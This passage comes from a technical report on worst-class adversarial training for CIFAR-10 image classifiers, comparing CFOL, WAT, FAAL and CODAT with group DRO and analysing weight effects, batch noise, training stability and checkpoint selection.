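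### Classes as groups

Group DRO does not specify the loss, so the loss can include an attack. If the groups are the $K$ classes and each image's loss is computed after the attack, the group risks are the class risks $R_k$, and the group DRO objective becomes the worst-class objective. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* writes the objective in this form before adding FAAL's limit on the weights.

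The idea of using classes as groups predates the use of group DRO against spurious correlations. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proposed a form of DRO in which only the proportions of groups vary, and suggested class labels as one of the simplest groupings. For a chi-squared uncertainty set and groups of equal size, their formulas for the worst-case risk and the weights are identical to CODAT's. Both methods drop the non-negativity constraint, but Hu and colleagues said that this requires a fairly small radius. CODAT's main addition is therefore the attack inside the loss.

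The two settings still differ, because CIFAR-10's classes are balanced, while group DRO is usually applied to groups of very unequal size. Part of group DRO's benefit comes from giving small groups as much weight as large ones. Sagawa and colleagues measured this part separately, and their experiments also used CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue. The table gives each method's test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, after tuning.

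| Dataset | Average loss | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, equal weights account for more than 85% of group DRO's gain. Standard adversarial training on a balanced dataset already weights classes equally, so the relevant comparison for worst-class training is between the last two columns. The gains between those columns are 3.4, 5.6 and 12.9 percentage points, and CFOL's 8.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 falls within that range.

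Classes are also the labels that the network has to predict, whereas each label in Waterbirds covers two groups. Raising the weight of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water makes the background a poor cue, and a network that recognizes the birds themselves can do well on all four groups. Raising the weight of cats in CIFAR-10 pushes the network to predict "cat" more often, at the expense of dogs and other similar classes, without removing any misleading cue. Class weights therefore probably involve a harder trade-off than group weights, but they need no extra annotation because the label already gives the group.

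### When the network fits all its training data

Sagawa and colleagues first trained large networks with the usual settings until they fitted almost every training example. They then repeated the experiments with much stronger regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One form was a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, set to 10,000 times its usual value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

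| Dataset | Regularization | Training set, average loss | Training set, group DRO | Test set, average loss | Test set, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Large penalty | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Usual | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Large penalty | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
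| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Usual | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. A network with zero loss on every training example has zero training risk on every group, so it minimizes both the average and the maximum group risk. The poor test results come entirely from a failure to generalize, which the group weights do not address. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 17 points even though both networks fitted the training set perfectly.

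Strong regularization forces the network to make some training errors, and the objective determines which group they occur in. Minimizing the average loss puts them in the rare group, whose test accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. The 63-point gap between this result and group DRO's 84.6% therefore overstates the benefit of group DRO. The tuned results in the earlier table, 63.7% and 91.4%, give a fairer comparison.

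Even with the large penalty, test accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points below training accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's risk before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by tuning. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The adjustment would have no effect on CIFAR-10, where the classes are the same size, because it would add the same number to every class's risk. WAT's validation losses serve a similar purpose, since they already include each class's gap between training and new images.

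### Why weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had found the same problem with fixed class weights. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they no longer had a clear effect on the share of test images classified as dogs. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this, as long as the network could still fit the training set.

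Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain this most simply for a linear model with squared loss (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is training on the average loss). If example $i$ has weight $q_i^t$ in step $t$, the update is

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t-\eta_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^t\big(\langle\theta^t,x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i ,$$

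where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point that the model can reach in this way fits all the examples. The weights affect the route and the speed, but any run whose training error goes to zero ends at that point. The weights may even change during training, so the result covers group DRO. Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide networks, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value.

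Cross-entropy leads to a similar result by a different route. Suppose a two-class model classifies an example correctly with a large margin $M$, the amount by which its raw score favours the correct class. The loss is then close to $e^{-M}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-M}=e^{-(M-\ln w)} .$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 256\approx5.5$. That matters when margins are around 5. But once a network has fitted every example, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all its margins, and a fixed difference of 5.5 becomes negligible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, use margins to explain Byrd and Lipton's finding formally.

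Penalizing large parameters stops the margins from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not penalize large parameters, did not restore it. Zhai and colleagues show that a weak penalty is not enough. If the training risk of a wide network with squared loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the network's outputs end up within order $\sqrt\epsilon$ of those from ordinary training on the average loss.

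### Does this happen in adversarial training?

Fitting every allowed perturbation of an image is much harder than fitting the image alone, so robust training loss usually stays well above zero and class weights should keep much of their effect. Sagawa and colleagues point to earlier work in which the training loss did not vanish when networks were trained against small input perturbations. A network that must make some errors behaves like the smaller models for which reweighting was designed, in that the weights determine which errors it makes. The gains of CFOL, WAT and FAAL over equal weighting are direct evidence that class weights still have an effect in adversarial training.

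Batch normalization and early stopping, both common in these experiments, also help. The networks are mostly ResNets with batch normalization. Byrd and Lipton found that class weights still affected such a network after 1,000 epochs, but not when they removed the batch normalization, and they could not fully explain why. CFOL and WAT select one of the networks saved during training by its results on held-out images, which is a form of early stopping.

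However, the protection weakens as training continues. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust test error on CIFAR-10 starts rising again soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Lee and colleagues found that networks can also memorize hard images under attack, and giving a memorized class a higher weight has less effect because less of its training loss remains. The failure that Sagawa and colleagues describe is therefore a danger mainly for long runs and large networks, rather than a general objection to worst-class adversarial training.

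If a network fits all its training data, every class has zero training risk, and so does every mixture of classes. Restricting the class weights to a smaller uncertainty set therefore only brings the objective closer to the average. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* offers FAAL's smaller set as an alternative to strong regularization, but it cannot replace regularization in such a network. FAAL may have other advantages.

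### When DRO gives the same classifier as the average

Hu and colleagues prove a different negative result that holds for networks of any size. In DRO over individual examples, an adversary can choose a weight for each example, subject to a limit on the divergence from equal weights. Under zero-one loss, this form of DRO ranks classifiers in the same order as their average error.

The chi-squared case shows why. With zero-one loss, every image has a loss of 0 or 1. The adversary can gain only by moving weight from correctly classified images to misclassified ones, so all that matters is the share $e$ of images that the classifier gets wrong. Losses of 0 and 1 with mean $e$ have variance $e(1-e)$, so by the chi-squared formula the worst-case error at radius $\delta$ is

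$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)} ,$$

until it reaches 1. At $\delta=0.5$, an average error of 0.20 gives 0.48 and an average error of 0.30 gives 0.62. A lower average error always gives a lower worst case as long as the worst case is below 1. Once it reaches 1, the objective can no longer tell the classifiers apart.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for CVaR in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. A deterministic classifier that minimizes the average zero-one loss $e$ also minimizes the CVaR over examples, because the CVaR at level $\alpha$ is $e/\alpha$ until it reaches 1. To avoid this, they use randomized classifiers, whose expected loss on an example can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

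Class-level DRO avoids the problem for a similar reason. Its adversary reweights class error rates, which can also take any value between 0 and 1, and must give all images in a class the same weight. The next table shows the results of applying both kinds of DRO, with a chi-squared radius of 0.3, to the five-class example and to changes A and B from the start of the report.

| | Average error | Worst mixture of images | Worst mixture of classes |
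|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.600 |
| After change A | 0.496 | 0.770 | 0.620 |
| After change B | 0.508 | 0.782 | 0.570 |

Change A is better under DRO over images and under the average, while change B is better under DRO over classes and under the worst-class objective. The theorem therefore does not hold for DRO over classes. Including an attack does not affect this, since each image still counts as either right or wrong.

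Training uses cross-entropy instead of zero-one loss, and Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for such losses. The first assumes that the model can represent any function and the trainer knows the true distribution. In that case, DRO over examples can still lead to the classifier with the lowest average error. The second covers limited data and a restricted model with a single output score. Every stationary point of DRO is then also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on high-loss examples. This makes the network more sensitive to outliers but not necessarily more robust to distribution shift. Both proofs again rely on the adversary being free to weight each example separately.

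*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* relies on this work for its claim that the whole simplex is too pessimistic, but the theorems do not support that claim. Hu and colleagues did not study adversarial training. They state that their theorems fail once the weights are tied to groups, and they recommend such groups as the remedy. The theorems do not apply to FAAL because it weights whole classes, and for the same reason they do not apply to WAT, which uses the full simplex. FAAL's radius makes no difference here, since the theorems cover DRO over examples at small radii as well as large ones.

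Hu and colleagues also tested class-level DRO by training linear models on eight datasets and measuring the worst-case error over class proportions within a KL radius of 0.5. Class-level DRO gave a lower worst-case error than average-loss training on seven of the eight. On the *adult* dataset, for example, average-loss training and DRO over examples both had a worst-case error of 30.4%, while class-level DRO had 19.1%. Its average error was higher, at 18.7% compared with 15.3%. On the remaining dataset, *satimage*, it raised the average error from 25.2% to 32.2% without improving the worst case.

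### Moving images and changing proportions

Class weights change how much existing images count but add no new ones. The usual KL and chi-squared sets around a training set likewise contain only reweightings of its images. To allow for changed images, DRO often uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given distance of the training distribution, including ones over images not in the training set.

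A limit on the 1-Wasserstein distance restricts the average movement, so with ten images and a budget of 8 pixel levels, an adversary could move one image by 80 levels and leave the other nine alone. A limit on the infinite-order distance $W_\infty$ applies to each image separately. If movement is measured by the largest change to any pixel value, the worst case within a $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ comes from applying the usual attack to each image.

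Worst-class adversarial training therefore combines two kinds of DRO:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{p\in\Delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ \max_{Q_k:\,W_\infty(Q_k,P_k)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q_k}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution of the training images in class $k$. The inner maximum moves the images within each class, and the outer one changes the proportions of the classes. The division between the two kinds is partly a matter of formulation. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, show that a more general distance, which compares distributions on different spaces, yields both group DRO and CVaR as special cases.

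*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) uses the same two-level structure for spurious correlations. It measures distance between features in the network's last hidden layer, not between pixels, and gives smaller groups a larger radius because their training images may not represent them well. A group of $n_g$ images has a radius of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so a group with a hundredth as many images has a radius ten times as large, while balanced classes would all have the same radius.

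Their algorithm adds one operation to group DRO. After drawing an example, it moves the example's features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss and projects them back into the permitted ball. It then uses the loss on the moved features to update the group weight and the network. The resulting objective is an upper bound on the intended one, because the ball may contain features that no real image would produce.

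Jo and colleagues tested the method by changing the smallest group between training and testing. Their third dataset is a coloured version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, in which colour is the misleading cue. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, over three runs.

| Dataset | Smallest group at test time | Group DRO | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Digits rotated by 90° | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 71.8 ± 2.8 |
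| Waterbirds | Seabirds instead of waterfowl | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | People with glasses instead of without | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |

The 12-point gain on CelebA is convincing, but the gain on coloured MNIST is smaller than group DRO's variation between runs. On the original versions of the datasets, the combined method led by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, so most of its benefit appears when the images within a group change. These tests use natural changes rather than attacks, and a small change to the pixels can change the features a lot, so the results do not imply robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack.

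Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, combine group DRO with 1-Wasserstein balls instead. Finding the exact worst case within such a ball is usually intractable for a neural network, so they replace the radius with a penalty. For each training example $(x,y)$, the algorithm searches by gradient ascent for an altered example $(x',y')$ that maximizes

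$$\ell(f_\theta(x'),y')-\lambda\,c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the alteration and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The algorithm then updates the group weights exponentially, as in group DRO, and takes a gradient step on the network. With a penalty, an example moves only as far as the increase in loss justifies. Standard adversarial training instead gives every image the same maximum perturbation, so a trainer can state in advance which attacks it covers.

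### Attacks and accuracy on subgroups

Class weights cannot protect subgroups within a class, since a cat in an unusual setting gets the same weight as any other cat. Adversarial training can help or harm such subgroups. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied when it does each in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, using a linear classifier with two kinds of features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious one agrees with it in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. They then compared the two on clean test data in which all subgroups were equally common.

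When the correlation was moderate, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test set for a wide range of feature strengths. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one, and otherwise they could lower accuracy. $\ell_2$ perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy.

A rough calculation suggests why the strength of the correlation matters. Suppose the core feature has an average value of 1 in the direction of the correct label, and the spurious feature has magnitude 1.5 and agrees with the label 70% of the time. The spurious feature's average value in the correct direction is then $(0.7-0.3)\times1.5=0.6$. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.1 can reduce each average by 0.1, which is 10% of the core signal but 17% of the spurious one, so the classifier has reason to rely more on the core feature.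 If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, its average is 1.35 and it loses only 7%, so the classifier has reason to rely more on the spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they perturbed the data at every training step, as standard adversarial training does. However, all their experiments used linear classifiers and synthetic data, because feature strength is hard to measure in real images. They do not predict which CIFAR-10 subgroups an attack would help or harm. Protecting those subgroups directly would require subgroup labels, so that a trainer could split each class into smaller groups and apply group DRO to them.

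## Stability in training

A worst-class method gives more weight to the class with the highest measured loss, and the network then changes in response. Both steps can make training unstable. The measured losses are noisy, so the method may give more weight to a class that only looks hard, and a network that improves on one class may get worse on another.

### Noise in a single batch

FAAL and CODAT measure class losses on one batch at a time. In a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, each class has 12.8 images on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4. If the network's true robust error on a class is 0.50, its measured error on 13 images has a standard deviation of 0.14. The measured gap between two equally hard classes therefore has a standard deviation of 0.20.

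This noise is about as large as the real differences between classes. Li and Liu report the variance of the ten class accuracies under 100-step PGD, which was 0.025 for TRADES and 0.013 for WAT. Measuring each class on 13 images adds about 0.016. Noise would therefore make up about two fifths of the variance seen in a batch for the TRADES network and more than half for the WAT network. The more evenly a network performs across classes, the more its batch-based weights follow noise. (These figures are for error rates. The share would differ for the cross-entropy that CODAT uses.)

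FAAL and CODAT also move the class weights just as far when the class losses differ slightly as when they differ a lot. Unless all the measured losses are equal, the worst case lies on the boundary of the uncertainty set, so the weights move the full radius. For CODAT with $\tau=0.3$ and ten classes, a typical weight differs from the uniform value of 0.10 by about 0.055. Even if the classes were equally hard, noise in the measured losses would move the weights by that much, in a random direction for each batch.

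CIFAR-100 is much harder because a batch of 128 contains, on average, no images of about 28 classes and only one image each of another 36. When a class has one image, its weight is a weight on that image, so the method comes close to DRO over single images, which has the drawbacks that Hu and colleagues describe. FAAL's smaller radius of 0.05 on CIFAR-100 limits how far this noise can move the weights.

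Noise affects CFOL far less because its steps are so small. Each sampled class adds a noisy estimate to the scores, with a variance of at most $2K=20$. Over an epoch of 50,000 images at $\eta=2\times10^{-6}$, the accumulated noise in a score has a standard deviation of at most 0.002. Over the same epoch, the score of a class with a robust error of 0.50 rises by about 0.05.

### Why the maximum overstates the risk

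Averaging over many batches does not remove all of the error, because the maximum of noisy losses is too high on average. Let $\hat R_k$ be the loss of class $k$ measured on a batch, and suppose that its expected value is the true risk $R_k$. Then for any set $\mathcal P$ of class weights,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\sum_k p_k\hat R_k\Big]\ \ge\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P}\sum_k p_kR_k .$$

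The weights that are worst for the true risks are available in every batch, so the maximum in each batch is at least as high as the loss under those weights. The expected maximum is therefore at least as high as the expected loss under those weights, which equals the right side.

If all ten classes have a true error of 0.50 and each has 13 images in the batch, the highest measured class error is 0.71 on average. This overestimate shrinks if one class is much harder than the others, because noise then rarely changes which class is worst.

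The overestimate is harmful because it varies and so affects the gradient. A class gets extra weight when its images in the batch happen to be hard, and the same images then supply the gradient for that class. Part of the extra weight therefore goes to hard images instead of hard classes. Lee and colleagues found that networks tend to memorize such images without becoming more robust on new ones.

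For CVaR over single images, the bias is downward instead. With a batch of one image, the CVaR is that image's loss, and its expected value is the ordinary average. In general, the dual form chooses the best $\lambda$ for each batch, and the expected value of these minima cannot exceed the minimum for the full dataset. A small batch often contains too few images from the worst part of the data. FAAL's scores on CIFAR-100 are also biased downward, because it gives every class missing from the batch the lowest possible margin, −1.

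### Wide sets and failed training

Label CVaR combines noisy batch losses with a wide uncertainty set. Pethick and colleagues used it to train one network on CIFAR-10 for each of five values of $\alpha$, and tested each network with 20-step PGD.

| $\alpha$ | Largest weight on one class | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 15.9 |
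| 0.2 | 0.50 | 51.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 51.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 51.7 | 24.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 52.5 | 17.6 |

Four of the five networks did worse on the worst class than standard training, which averages 20.7%. At $\alpha=0.1$ the set is the whole simplex, and all the weight goes to whichever class looks worst in the batch. At $\alpha=0.2$ the cap is close to CFOL's maximum weight of 0.55, but CFOL reached 32.0%. CFOL differs from label CVaR mainly in that it puts a floor under every weight and updates the weights slowly. Pethick and colleagues credit the floor with preventing CVaR's known high variance. Their main comparison uses the label CVaR result at $\alpha=0.8$, which is 24.4%. The cap at that setting is much lower than CFOL's, so label CVaR's small gain there does not show that a larger set failed to help.

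CODAT also does badly when the set is wide. In the sweep by Zhi and colleagues described earlier, worst-class accuracy rose and then fell as the radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0, and large radii could make training fail.

The negative weights that CODAT's formula gives at large radii may be one reason average accuracy falls and the gain on the worst class eventually disappears, though this is only an inference. For ten evenly spaced risks and $\tau=2$, three classes would have negative weights, the lowest being −0.12, so training would increase the loss on the three easiest classes.

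However, there are two reasons to doubt that negative weights alone make training fail. First, a negative weight raises an easy class's loss toward the average, and the weight becomes positive again before the loss reaches it. Second, Zhi and colleagues obtained their best WideResNet-34-10 results at $\tau=0.8$, where most batches probably produce a negative weight. Batch noise makes negative weights common even at smaller radii. If the ten measured losses were normally distributed around the same value, about 30% of batches would produce a negative weight at $\tau=0.3$.

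A second explanation, also an inference, is that a wide set can give guessing a lower objective than partial learning. A network that gives all ten classes equal probabilities has a loss of 2.30 on every image, so its CODAT objective is 2.30 at every radius. Suppose that a partly trained network has an average loss of 2.0 on every class, and that the losses of individual images have a standard deviation of 1. With 13 images per class, batch noise alone raises its objective to about 2.14 at $\tau=0.3$ and 2.37 at $\tau=2$. Gradient descent would therefore favour the guessing network at the larger radius. This could happen even without negative weights, because the exact solution with non-negative weights would give about 2.32, still above 2.30, if the measured class losses were evenly spaced.

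The two explanations predict different failures. If guessing is the problem, a failed run should have a loss near 2.30 on every class, and starting with a small radius should help. If negative weights are the problem, the easy classes should get worse while the network still learns the others. Recording the class losses and the smallest weight during a failed run would help tell the two explanations apart.

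### How far and how fast the weights move

CFOL's mixing parameter $\gamma$ controls how far its weights can move. In the CIFAR-10 sweep described earlier, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 raised worst-class robust accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered the average by 1.0. With three runs per setting, the standard error is about 3.5 points for the gain and about 0.1 for the loss. The sweep is therefore much stronger evidence that a lower $\gamma$ reduces average accuracy than that it improves worst-class accuracy. Average accuracy over the two worst classes rose from 28.8% to 33.9%, which is somewhat better evidence that letting the weights move further helps.

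The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the class weights change. Li and Liu tested four values of $\eta$ for WAT with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first row is TRADES without class weights.

| $\eta$ | AutoAttack average (%) | AutoAttack worst class (%) | CW worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6 | 21.7 | 24.1 |
| 0.01 | 47.7 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| 0.05 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 31.7 |
| 0.1 | 46.0 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
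| 0.5 | 44.0 | 31.1 | 32.5 |

The smallest step size has little effect because training ends before the class weights change much. If one class's loss stays 0.5 above another's, then at $\eta=0.01$ its weight grows to only $e^{0.5}\approx1.6$ times the other's after 100 epochs. At $\eta=0.1$ the weights reach that ratio in ten epochs, and at 0.5 in two. Raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 brought no clear benefit. Worst-class accuracy rose by 1.0 point under AutoAttack but fell by 0.8 under CW, and average accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.1 points. Li and Liu report no repeated runs, so differences of about a point on the worst class are weak evidence.

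CFOL tolerates a fairly wide range of step sizes. Between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, its worst-class accuracy varied from 27.0% to 32.0%, which is within the variation between repeated runs, and its average accuracy fell steadily from 50.8% to 49.3%. FOL, which gives every image its own weight, was more sensitive to step size. Raising its step size from $10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ lowered average accuracy from 51.1% to 42.8% and worst-class accuracy from 23.7% to 15.6%. At $5\times10^{-6}$, CFOL had an average accuracy of 49.6% and a worst-class accuracy of 30.0%. With equal sampling, CFOL has about 5,000 draws per epoch for each class weight, while FOL has one for each image weight.

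For both methods, the best step size was smaller than the theory recommends. Pethick and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistake bound does not hold for every sequence of images. The small step keeps the sampling close to uniform at first, so the network has time to learn all the classes before the sampling shifts towards the hard ones. They suggest creating this gradual start by decreasing $\gamma$ during training instead.

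### Variation between runs

Pethick and colleagues ran standard training and CFOL on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds each. The table gives means and standard deviations as percentages.

| Accuracy | Standard training | CFOL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, average | 83.2 ± 0.7 | 83.1 ± 0.5 |
| Clean, worst class | 57.5 ± 5.1 | 68.4 ± 1.2 |
| Robust, average | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 0.1 |
| Robust, two worst classes | 25.4 ± 4.3 | 33.9 ± 4.0 |
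| Robust, worst class | 20.7 ± 2.5 | 30.8 ± 5.2 |

Worst-class accuracy varies far more than average accuracy under both methods. CFOL's standard deviation on the robust worst class is twice that of standard training, but three runs are too few to establish that CFOL is less stable. If the two methods were equally variable, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 40% of the time. CFOL varied less on the clean worst class, and the methods varied about equally on the two worst classes under attack. Some of the variation may come from the choice of checkpoint, which depended only on average robust accuracy.

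The mean gain in worst-class robust accuracy is 10.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.3. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends from roughly zero to 21 points. Single comparisons on other networks and datasets make a real gain more likely, though its size remains uncertain. CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy from 19.4% to 30.7% with the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, and from 28.5% to 39.1% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. When each method is run only once, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one is better.

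### Class accuracies that rise and fall

Robust accuracy on individual classes can also fall during a run. Pethick and colleagues plotted the robust validation accuracy of each CIFAR-10 class by epoch. Bird, cat, deer and dog were the hardest classes throughout. Under CFOL and FOL, class accuracies did not rise steadily. Airplane accuracy, for example, dropped at epoch 100, when the learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value.

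Pethick and colleagues call this behaviour curious but do not explain it. One likely cause is that a lower learning rate lets the network fit the current class weights more closely, and by epoch 100 those weights favour the hard classes. An easy class such as airplane then loses accuracy until its mistakes raise its weight again, which takes many epochs at CFOL's step size.

Such swings are a known problem when two players update against each other. The simplest example is a game where one player picks $x$ to lower the product $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to raise it. The solution is $x=y=0$, but if both players take ordinary gradient steps, they circle around it and drift outwards. Training a network against class weights is more complicated, but the mechanism is similar. By the time the weights have responded to a hard class, the network may already have improved on it.

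### Starting late and averaging the network

FAAL and WAT avoid some of this instability in different ways. WAT updates its class weights once per epoch from validation images, so the weights do not follow the noise of single batches. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* objects that random batches can shift the class distribution quickly, so weights from an earlier epoch may no longer fit. But these shifts are sampling noise that the test set does not share, and the network changes little between batches. Current weights are more useful after a sudden real change, such as a cut in the learning rate.

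When training from scratch, FAAL starts at epoch 100. Even the easy classes have high losses early on, so the late start avoids mistaking a lack of training for real difficulty. The learning rate also drops from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100. Each noisy set of class weights then moves the network about a tenth as far, so the noise of many batches partly cancels out. The rate drops again, to 0.001, at epoch 150, when the radius increases. FAAL's two-epoch fine-tuning has the same advantages because it uses the same two lower rates and starts from a fully trained network.

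FAAL also averages the network's parameters, updating the average after each training step:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\beta\bar\theta+(1-\beta)\theta .$$

Here $\beta$ is slightly below 1, so recent networks influence the average most. If training swings between networks that are better on cats and networks that are better on dogs, the average lies between them. Averaging is safer late in training, when the learning rate is low and successive networks are similar. It reduces random swings but cannot correct the bias from maximizing over noisy losses.

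### ALSO

ALSO, the optimizer of Feoktistov and colleagues, replaces sudden changes in the weights with gradual ones. They argue against computing the exact worst-case weights at every step, because high early losses may only reflect too little training and because exact weights can overfit to outliers. Leaving aside a small rescaling of the step size, ALSO updates the weight of group $k$ by

$$\ln p_k\leftarrow\ln p_k+\eta\big(2\hat R_k^{\,t}-\hat R_k^{\,t-1}-\lambda\ln(Kp_k)\big),$$

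and then rescales the weights to sum to one. This is Hedge with two changes. (The printed algorithm for ALSO appears to have lost a minus sign and would lower the weight of hard groups. The simpler algorithm that precedes it in the paper has the correct sign.)

The first change is the last term, which comes from a KL penalty and pulls the weights towards equality. It makes the influence of each loss fade over time in ALSO, whereas Hedge counts a high loss in the first epoch as much as one in the latest epoch. A class therefore gradually loses its extra weight after it improves. If the losses stayed constant, the weights would settle in proportion to $e^{R_k/\lambda}$.

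The second change is the "optimistic" step, which uses twice the latest loss minus the previous loss. If a class's loss has just fallen from 0.70 to 0.60, the update uses 0.50, as if the loss would fall by the same amount again. This damps the circling in the $xy$ game because each player reacts to where the other is heading. Feoktistov and colleagues apply the same correction to the network's gradient before passing it to Adam.

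Tests of ALSO without the optimistic step give mixed support for that step. On a weather forecasting dataset, removing it raised the error from 1.493 to 1.521, the same error as AdamW, a standard version of Adam. On most of the other tabular datasets, the difference was negligible. The evidence that ALSO is easy to tune is stronger. On imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, it outperformed AdamW with fixed class weights at every tested combination of step size and penalty.

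ALSO's experiment on adversarial robustness is much less relevant to worst-class training. Feoktistov and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from MNIST for one epoch, then continued training it on altered images. The alterations included image transformations and FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. ALSO assigned weights to the types of alteration rather than the digits, and these weights determined how often training used each type. ALSO had higher mean accuracy over all alterations than AdamW and the other DRO methods. The experiment does not show whether ALSO improves accuracy on the worst alteration, and it did not measure worst-class accuracy. ALSO's fading memory and gradual updates address problems that CFOL, WAT, FAAL and CODAT all face to some degree, but showing that they help would require training with class weights on CIFAR-10 with several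 seeds.

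## How much of the gain comes from the objective

In the papers that introduced them, CFOL, WAT, FAAL and CODAT all beat standard adversarial training on the worst class of CIFAR-10. Those gains also depend on which checkpoint the researchers tested, which loss they built on and how well they tuned the baseline, and some are much smaller when these factors are separated out.

### Choosing the checkpoint

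Training produces a network after every epoch, and researchers must choose which one to test. In their main experiments, Pethick and colleagues chose the network with the highest average robust accuracy on held-out images. Worst-class accuracy fluctuates much more between epochs than the average does, so two networks with almost the same average can differ considerably on the worst class. Choosing the network by its held-out worst-class accuracy may therefore improve worst-class accuracy without any change to training.

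Pethick and colleagues tried this too. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, in per cent.

| Training | Worst class, chosen by average | Worst class, chosen by worst class | Average, chosen by worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.5 | 28.6 | 49.1 |
| FOL | 23.7 | 27.8 | 49.8 |
| Label CVaR | 24.4 | 24.5 | 51.3 |
| CFOL | 32.0 | 32.6 | 49.4 |

With the better checkpoint for standard training, CFOL's worst-class lead falls from 8.5 points to 4.0, so the choice of checkpoint accounts for about half of the original lead. That checkpoint also lowers standard training's average accuracy by 2.3 points, leaving it slightly behind CFOL on that measure as well. On clean images, however, CFOL's worst-class lead grows from 5.0 points to 6.8.

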